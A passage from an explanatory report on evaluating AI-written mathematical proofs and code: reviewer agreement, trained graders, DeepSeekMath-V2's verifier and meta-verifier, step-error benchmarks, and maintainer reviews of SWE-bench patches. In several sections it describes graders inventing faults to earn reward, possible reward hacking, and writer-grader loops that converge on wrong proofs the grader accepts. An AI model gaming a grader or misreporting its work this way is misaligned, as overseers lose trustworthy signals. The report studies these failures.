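Agreement is the same in both columns, but the reviewers make twice as many errors in the second. The number 50 is invented, and grading more proofs twice would not reveal the true number. Finding it would require a reader with much more time, a formal proof, or faults that someone had planted and recorded. Even in the first column, the false positive rate is nearly double the 5% estimate, because all the grading errors are on faulty proofs.

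### Right answers with wrong proofs

One part of the collection measures how often correct final answers come with valid reasoning, which outcome supervision does not check. Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems with final answers from recent competitions, kept only solutions that reached the right answer, and had the reviewers judge the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were about equally good at finding answers. When a solution also needed a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

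A developer who compared the three models by their answers would therefore have missed a large difference in their reasoning. Faulty proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

### A small grader trained on the verdicts

Dekoninck and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 8 billion parameters to predict the verdicts. Given a problem and a proof, the model reasoned about them and labeled the proof correct or incorrect. It received a reward when its label matched the human verdict. The training set had only 1,733 proofs.

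On 292 proofs of other problems, the trained grader matched the human verdict 83.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% before training. Taking the majority of five attempts raised its score to 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a little below GPT-5's 90.8%. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's score of about 61%.

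The paper compares these scores with the 90.4% agreement between reviewers and concludes that the best models judge proofs at human level. That is fair if it means that GPT-5 agrees with a reviewer about as often as another reviewer would. But the test can't show whether GPT-5 or the reviewer is right. If the reviewer overlooked an error, a grader gets credit for overlooking it too and loses credit for finding it. The small grader was trained on reviewers' verdicts, so it may have learned to approve the errors that they tended to miss.

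Training also helped less on other material, where the gain over the untrained model fell from 17 points to less than 5. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the trained model scored 77.0% with five attempts, against 72.4% for the untrained model.

When four models judged their own and one another's proofs, three were least accurate on the proofs they had written themselves. o3 judged only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. This matters because many training methods use the same model to write and to grade.

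### DeepSeekMath-V2: from expert scores to a reward

Companies can use a proof grader to train models as well as to test them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek used one for training. DeepSeek had trained its earlier reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, but most proof problems don't have a final answer.

The developers collected 17,503 problems from a competition mathematics website. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap. The paper's description of the method omits the number of experts and how often they agreed.

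These scores trained a grader, which reads a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of its own. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader earns a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it follows the required format. For a proof that the expert scored 0.5, a grader earns 1 for answering 0.5, and 0.5 for answering either 0 or 1.

The formula leaves out the faults the grader lists. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it never deals with negative numbers. A grader that also answers 0 but blames a valid line still gets the full reward. It can therefore learn to recognize proofs that look weak and then make up a reason. CriticGPT's reviewers faced a similar problem with nonexistent bugs.

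To discourage the grader from inventing faults, DeepSeek also had the experts review its analyses. They scored each analysis 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults it listed were real and justified the grader's score. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' scores, then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. A correct score supported by invented faults now receives little or no reward.

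The average quality of the grader's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed just as accurate. But the grader was trained on rewards from the same meta-verifier, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. New expert marks would have been better evidence.

### Training the proof writer

With the grader in place, the developers used its score as the reward for writing proofs. They also wanted the writer to check its own work. A model that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. So the writer had to add an assessment of its proof, and the reward covered both parts:

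R = 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The developers calculated the quality of the self-assessment by multiplying two numbers. One is how close the writer's score comes to the grader's, by the same formula as before. The other is the meta-verifier's score for the written analysis. The rewards below assume full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's score for its own proof | Reward |
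|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that can't repair a fault earns more if it reports the fault, and it earns the most if it finds and repairs its faults before answering. But the reward for honesty actually rewards agreement with the grader. The second row includes the case where the grader has overlooked a fatal error. A writer that reports the error then loses 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect gets the full reward.

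### How automatic labels replaced the experts

The writer's proofs improved, and their remaining errors became subtler, so the grader needed new training examples that were harder to label. At first the developers had the grader analyze each proof several times, which gave the experts a list of suspected faults to check. They found that checking a suspected fault was easier than finding one from scratch, for models as well as people. This led them to automate the labels:

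1. The grader writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives checking, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

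Repeating the analysis helps when the grader detects an error only some of the time. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a particular error in each analysis, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, with 16 analyses and 99.9% with 64. If the grader can't detect the error at all, repetition doesn't help, and the faulty proof enters the next round of training with a perfect score.

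In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human labels entirely, so expert verdicts influenced training only through the models that had learned from them. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automatic labels well aligned with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

Experts also marked the proofs that the finished system graded highest, and their marks are the best evidence that it worked. For hard problems, the model started with 64 proofs, graded each 64 times, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 gradings, for up to 16 rounds. The experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 gradings, and on the others it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

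Some of the paper's other results rest on weaker evidence. DeepSeek used its own grader to compare its model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems and to measure the gains from repeated revision. Its model was trained to score well with this grader, which gives it an advantage in these tests that it wouldn't have with human judges.

### When the writer and the grader share a blind spot

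In each round, DeepSeek trained the grader first and then trained the proof writer starting from the grader's weights. A combined model became the next round's grader. In the final contest runs, a single model wrote and graded the proofs. This arrangement makes the grader more likely to miss the same errors as the writer, and training can spread such consistent mistakes.

Automatic grading can fail badly even without any training, as a system built by Huang and Yang shows. One copy of a model wrote a proof, another criticized it, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this system on 30 hard problems. On 28 of them, the system produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. Most of these solutions were completely wrong according to a separate grader that had a human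 reference solution. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the internal grader's instructions.

They call this trap a "cognitive well". Each revision removes whatever the grader flagged, and the process can end with a wrong proof that the grader accepts. Five gradings by the same model with the same instructions are then closer to one independent check than to five. Dang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek graded each proof 64 times for this reason, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 per problem.

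Their remedy is to check the doubtful claim separately from the proof. One fresh copy of the model tries to prove the claim without seeing the surrounding argument, and another tries to disprove it. With this method, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems, at about $9 per problem. Human experts who didn't know the automatic scores graded two of the runs that used older Gemini models, and their marks were highly consistent with those scores.

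Another defense is to make approval harder. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a grader with the help of a meta-verifier and expert labels, but accepts a proof only if the grader approves it in all eight attempts. If the attempts are independent, a faulty proof with a 70% chance of passing each one has about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of passing all eight. The rule also rejects more sound proofs, since one with a 97% chance of passing each attempt has only a 78% chance of passing all eight. The complete system outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs it hadn't trained on.

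Any mistakes in DeepSeek's grader can also reach other developers' models. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They kept the incorrect ones on purpose because even these might teach the model something about writing proofs. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes and a small open model applied them.

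### Partial credit and consensus

A verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't distinguish a proof with one gap from one that is entirely wrong. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) therefore used the olympiad scale from 0 to 7 in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of these schemes reasonable and of high quality. Three experts graded the proofs and could depart from the scheme when a proof took a different approach.

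More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. When scores differed by more, the two experts discussed their reasons. They had to agree on whether the proof was wrong (0), partial (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7).

Discussion works well when one expert has seen an error and can point to it, but it can't help if both have missed it. The experts could also consult an AI judgment before settling on a grade, which may have brought their scores closer to each other and to those of automatic graders.

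Ma and colleagues used these grades to design an automatic grader rather than train one. Their ProofGrader runs o3 five times with a reference solution and the marking scheme, then takes the median score. Its average error was 0.93 points. When o3 had neither document, it gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. ProofGrader still sometimes rewarded proofs that relied on a false central claim when they resembled the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods. Its accuracy also fell when its marking scheme differed from the experts', so part of its agreement with them comes from using the same scheme.

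Partial credit was useful for choosing among proofs. For each of 29 problems, experts graded 16 proofs written by o3. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that only answered correct or incorrect, and 4.62 for the best possible choices. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that finer comparisons helped o4-mini pick from its own proofs. Judging each proof separately raised the share of correct picks from 26% to 36%, and comparing proofs in pairs raised it to 47%.

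Research-level mathematics is harder to judge. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded answers to 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. By Dekoninck and colleagues' formula, 66.7% agreement would imply an error rate of 21% per reviewer. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, used a more careful grading process. Its 48 experts graded proofs only in areas where they had published, and spent more than 1,000 hours in total. Two experts read each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

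Automatic graders can look better than they are if a test compares only averages. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. But if a grader gave 7 points to a proof that deserved 0, and 0 to a proof that deserved 7, the average would not change. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks when the score of an individual proof matters, as it does when that score is a training reward.

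### Trojan-Bench: proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on proofs in which they had planted errors themselves, much as OpenAI's reviewers planted bugs in ChatGPT's code. They took official-quality solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chose a target score, and inserted errors that should lower the grade to that score. The resulting set, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions, some of them without errors. The most common planted errors were logical gaps (27 cases), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12).

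Two people graded every solution independently. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. The kappa between the two human graders was 0.76. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time.

The study covered 20 models. With the reference solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts, every model stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education. Without those documents, a grader also has to solve the problem itself, and the best model reached only 0.53.

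Most models graded too generously when they had the reference solution. On average, GPT-5 gave about one point too many, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, and the older GPT-4o gave 3.1 too many. One likely reason is that much of a sabotaged solution still matches the reference. Without the reference, some models became too harsh.

Besides grading generously, the models ordered the proofs less accurately than people did. Generosity alone might do little harm in training, since adding a point to every score leaves the order unchanged. Ordinary correlation, which ignores such a constant shift, was 0.89 between the two human graders, 0.62 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the best models in the study.

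These results look much worse than ProofGrader's. Ospanov and colleagues tried ProofGrader's instructions on four newer models, and agreement with the human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. An error hidden in an otherwise polished proof is probably harder to find than the errors in a typical failed attempt, which may have several. Trojan-Bench is therefore a demanding test, but it is also relevant, because a model that trains against a grader will stop making the errors that the grader catches. The test has only six problems, though. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

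Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve the graders. In their most successful method, a model argues for each possible score from 0 to 7, then judges those arguments. An algorithm spends more attempts on scores that look promising or have been tried less often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63, but the method needs a reference solution.

They also trained two models on 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors. Experts checked 50 of these solutions, and their scores were within a point of the intended score about 83% of the time. With a reference solution and marking scheme, training raised the smaller model's agreement from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger model's from 0.36 to 0.47. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, both models stayed below 0.1, barely better than chance.

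## Locating the first wrong step in long proofs and coding-agent records

A single score for a whole proof doesn't show where the proof goes wrong. Anyone who wants to repair the proof, or give a model feedback on each step, has to find the error. Finding it is harder than noticing that the proof has one, and reviewers who agree that a proof is faulty may still point to different lines.

### Agreeing on the first mistake

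For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics look for the first error in solutions by twelve open models. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification. Like PRM800K's reviewers, the annotators stopped at the first error they found.

The annotators didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but when they were unsure of the right approach, they hesitated over steps and became slower and less reliable. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions but still told them to check every step.

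Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three people gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three people agreed. The table covers the 3,400 that remained.

| Source of the problems | First three agreed (faulty solutions) | First three agreed (sound solutions) | Right answers with a wrong step |
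|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These rates overstate agreement because they leave out the solutions on which people couldn't agree. Even without those solutions, the first three annotators chose the same step in fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels cleaner but also makes the test easier than real reviewing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may come from the hardest problems.

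The last column shows how often solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step, which checking only the answer would miss. On Omni-MATH, 259 of 500 such solutions did. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the rates don't apply to current ones, but every model made more of these errors on harder problems.

General reasoning models soon did well on this test. In the original paper, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Researchers still use the test to compare PRMs. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly, and the best result came from a PRM trained on much more step-level data.

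### Labelling the steps after a mistake

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. The researchers kept 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a grader couldn't do well just by remembering the answer.

Hard2Verify's reviewers labelled every step, including those after the first error, so they needed a rule for steps that build on a mistake. If a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Some exams give credit for such work as "error carried forward". Hard2Verify's rule is stricter and counts a step as wrong if it depends in any way on an earlier wrong step.

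Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a rectangle that is 3 units longer than it is wide and has an area of 40.

| Step | Stopping at the first error | Hard2Verify's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the width w, so the length is w + 3. | Right | Right |
| 2. The area is 40, so w² + 3w − 40 = 0. | Right | Right |
| 3. This factors as (w − 8)(w + 5) = 0, so the width is 8. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. The length is 8 + 3 = 11. | No label | Wrong |
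| 5. The perimeter is twice the sum of the length and width. | No label | Right |
| 6. The perimeter is 2(8 + 11) = 38. | No label | Wrong |

The correct factors are (w + 8)(w − 5), which give a width of 5 and a perimeter of 26. Steps 4 and 6 contain no new mistake, but they use the wrong width. Step 5 is true whatever the width is, but Uesato and colleagues would have counted it as wrong too, because their labels treated every step after the first mistake as incorrect.

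Hard2Verify's labels therefore show which later steps a solver could keep. But to produce these labels, a reviewer has to work out what each step depends on, and a model trained on them could be penalized three times for one mistake.

The rule also covers unsupported claims. A step of the form "X follows from Y" earns no credit unless Y has enough support and X does follow from it. If a model writes that the second case is similar to the first, the reviewer has to check that the same argument works there.

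A missing case is awkward to label because the omitted reasoning has no line to mark. If the whole proof overlooks a case, reviewers mark the last step as wrong. If the gap is in an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that relies on it. For example, a model might claim to have covered all positive numbers after considering only whole numbers. Its reasoning about whole numbers can be correct, but its conclusion about all positive numbers is wrong.

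### Sixteen minutes a step

Fifty-two people labelled the solutions, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, though some took up to four hours. The work took over 500 hours in total, or about 16 minutes per step.

At that rate, producing as many step labels as PRM800K contains would take one person more than 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work. PRM800K's problems were easier, so its reviewers could work much faster, but the problems that now challenge strong models are more like those in Hard2Verify.

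The reviewers had official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Their three rounds of review checked existing annotations, so the rounds were less independent than the separate readings for ProcessBench. Reviewers who have seen a colleague's explanation may be less likely to question it.

### What weak graders let through

Reviewers marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) as wrong. Under the strict rule, a step marked wrong doesn't necessarily contain a new mistake. The published accuracy rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions were faulty, with an average of about five wrong steps per faulty solution. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

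Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 automatic graders on the same solutions. The weak graders accepted nearly every step. The last column below shows the result of applying each grader's rates to the 1,080 right and 780 wrong steps.

| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Wrong steps among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 29% |
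| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 40% |

Keeping only the steps that GPT-4.1 accepted would reduce the share of wrong steps from 42% to 39%, too small a gain to justify much effort.

Finding the first error was even harder. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best PRMs, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task here. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and it found the first error in only 2 of the 158 faulty solutions.

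Even a good grader can reject a solution for the wrong reason. When GPT-5 labeled solutions step by step, it flagged an error in 94% of the faulty ones, but the first step it flagged was the actual first error in only about 68%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) therefore treats misidentifying the first error as a separate kind of mistake from being too lenient or too harsh.

In one case that Pandit and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. This is like concluding that x² and 3x are the same expression because both equal 9 when x = 3. The human reviewers caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step. The model also accepted a proof by cases that omitted a case.

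OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 61.5 to 74.6 at labelling steps when it reasoned for longer. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by a smaller version made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work. On most problems, the models judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a very low standard, because if 55% of a model's steps are right, a grader that approves everything will also judge 55% of them correctly.

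### Newer graders

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, repeated the step-labelling test with GPT-5.4 and the original instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 the year before. Some of the remaining disagreements may be about how much justification a step needs, where the human label is open to question. With the researchers' own instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

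Three copies of gpt-oss-120b working together scored 82.3, 13 points higher than the best single copy. Each copy first lists the faults it finds, with the step number and a quotation for each. A moderator without access to the problem or the solution then runs a discussion until no copy offers a new argument. This cost about 6 cents per solution, whereas human labeling took about two and a half hours for each.

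Most of the gain comes from pooling what the copies find. In the tests with various groups of models, combining every reported fault did about as well as discussion, and sometimes better. Majority voting did much worse, because the models often noticed different wrong steps and a vote discarded any that only one had found. ProcessBench's rule that three people must agree could have a similar effect. If one annotator notices a subtle error and three others miss it, the solution stays in the test labelled as sound.

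*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also counts a step as wrong if any of several attempts flags it. With eight attempts, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, though each extra attempt can add false flags. To reduce these, the researchers have the model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and check the blocks one at a time. This produced 28% fewer false flags per proof than checking the original.

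One olympiad proof shows why the blocks help. It proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader of a long proof may remember the earlier result only vaguely, but a block puts the exact statement next to the argument that misuses it.

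Research papers are much harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of these errors even after eight attempts. The labels give only each error's location, so a grader could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for a bad reason. The researchers also used referees' reports that explain the errors in 16 AI-written proofs. GPT-5.5 found 66% of those errors in one attempt with the block method and 54% without it.

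Explaining the fault can also help with repairs. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions in which their graders had reported a fault. The model got 71.2% right when it saw only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when it also saw what was supposedly wrong and how serious it was. However, more than half of the 877 solutions already had the right answer. The graders had reported faults in about a third of all solutions with right answers, and without human labels nobody knows how many of those faults were real.

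### The decisive error in a coding agent's record

At each step of a task, a coding agent reasons about what to do, takes an action such as opening or editing a file, and reads the result. If the finished code fails a test, the cause may be dozens of steps earlier.

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, had people look for that cause in RootSE, a collection of 102 failed records. The records average 52 steps, with more than 5,000 characters in each. From 500 candidates, the researchers removed 88 with ambiguous task descriptions and another 48 whose tests checked for something the task hadn't mentioned. They then kept only records with exactly one failing test to make a single cause more likely, although real failures are often more complicated.

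The annotators had to find the "earliest decisive error". A step is decisive if replacing it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have led to success. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a brilliant enough first step could make almost any attempt succeed. The written guidelines narrow it by requiring a flawed plan, inference or action, and they don't count exploring a wrong idea as an error until the agent settles on it.

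Suppose a program displays the wrong date because of a fault in the code that formats it. An agent makes no error if it first suspects the date-reading code, inspects it and moves on. If it instead decides that the date-reading code is to blame and starts rewriting it, that decision is the error, even if every edit does what the agent intended.

Two annotators with three years of experience in software development labelled all the records independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78. They would rarely agree by chance with so many steps to choose from, so they probably chose the same step in nearly four-fifths of the records. They discussed their disagreements, and a third expert helped settle any that remained.

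To test the labels, the annotators corrected the marked step in 30 records and let the agent continue. It succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but it doesn't prove they were the earliest errors. It would also have been useful to resume agents from the same point without a correction, since some might have succeeded on a second try.

Wang, Xie and Huo then built an automatic system to find these errors. It hides most of the agent's tool output, uses the failed test to guess where to look, and opens hidden passages when it needs them. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it picked the exact step in 52.0% of records, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 55.9%, but its explanations matched the annotators' less often than with Sonnet (45.9% against 52.9%).

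The system did worst on early errors. It found the exact step 19–26% of the time, depending on the model, when the mistake came in the first fifth of the record, and 54–57% of the time when it was near the middle. Of its wrong guesses, 81% were too late, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start may work consistently towards the wrong goal, so nothing looks out of place until much later. Using these guesses as training feedback could penalise the agent for carrying out the wrong plan rather than for choosing it.

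### Training only on the parts worth imitating

Successful attempts contain mistakes too. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) saves the successful attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning or similar training, and uses another language model, GLM-5.2, to review them for passages the model should not learn to imitate. Those passages are masked, so they remain only as context.

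One problem is to count the different sequences of 2,014 values that a certain function can produce. In one attempt, the model counted 512 possible beginnings with two continuations each, for a total of 1,024. It then checked this count and found that for 17 of the beginnings, the two continuations are the same within the first 2,014 values, so the correct total is 495 × 2 + 17 = 1,007. In a later attempt, the model made the same mistake and never corrected it. ROSS trains the model on the correction in the earlier attempt but not on the miscount before it.

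Like RootSE's instructions, the ROSS instructions for reviewing coding agents' records allow a reasonable test of an idea to stay even if the idea turns out to be wrong. But RootSE's annotators look for the error that caused a failure, while the ROSS reviewer excludes any confirmed error, even if the agent later succeeds. Omissions are again difficult because when an agent forgets a necessary action, there is no text to exclude, and the reviewer mustn't remove a valid neighbouring line instead.

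Training with ROSS on a mix of mathematics, code and instruction following raised the model's average on six tests from 58.4% to 62.2%. Training on all the successful attempts in full lowered it to 57.7%. Using the same attempts as ROSS without excluding any passages gave 58.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the exclusions. The effect was smaller, about 0.7 percentage points, after training on mathematics alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, ROSS raised the success rate from 64.2% to 68.4%, compared with 65.2% for imitating successful attempts in full.

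The reviewer excluded about 10% of the text in mathematics and 26% in code. In mathematics, most of the samples with exclusions contained a mistake that the model later corrected. In code, unnecessary exploration was the main reason in roughly 70% of the samples with exclusions, although redundancy alone isn't an error under the reviewer's instructions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to be more direct.

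The evidence that the reviewer finds real faults is mostly indirect, since it comes from the trained model's performance rather than a comparison with human labels. Excluding the same amount of text at random would help show how much the reviewer's choices matter. The exclusions may also remove something useful. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model trained on complete successful attempts did better than the ROSS model on all three tests of coding and instruction following.

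## Maintainers' reviews of code that passes its tests

On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent succeeds if its patch (a set of changes to a project's code) passes tests that the agent can't see. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. In those projects, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official code. Maintainers can refuse a patch that passes every test, perhaps because it mishandles a case that no test covers or would be hard for later contributors to read.

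METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, had maintainers decide whether they would merge AI-written patches. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject good human work.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

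METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The 296 AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

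The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood when the issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a patch, and no batch of reviews contained two patches for the same issue. It asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. Projects usually run tests and style checks automatically on every pull request, but these no longer worked on the old versions, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's word that the patches had passed an automatic grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI patches because nobody had asked the agents to write proper tests.

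The maintainer reviewing each patch either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR paid maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

### Adjusting for good patches that maintainers reject

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. Most of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. They seem to have agreed fairly well about whether a patch was nearly ready, but much less about whether it was finished.

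METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. At an adjusted score of 100%, maintainers would accept the model's patches as often as they accepted the human ones.

The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. Suppose a share q of a model's patches deserves merging, and maintainers accept 68% of those and a share f of the rest. The acceptance rate is then:

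0.68q + f(1 − q)

An acceptance rate of 34% gives q = 50%, METR's figure, if f = 0, but q = 0.24/0.58, or 41%, if f = 0.10. The adjusted scores are therefore too high if maintainers sometimes accept faulty patches, as the reviewers in every earlier case did.

The 68% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some of the 32% may also not be noise, since a project's standards can change and a second maintainer can notice a real problem that the first one missed.

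### A large gap and an uncertain trend

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test-based scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects. It was about as large when METR counted any patch the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, so fussiness about the last details doesn't explain the gap.

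METR is less confident about the trend. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test-based score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

METR also used the scores to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports this length for Claude 4.5 Sonnet as about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Both figures are unreliable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, and METR had to extrapolate.

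The 24-point gap rests on the assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results. But with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and there is reason to suspect the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

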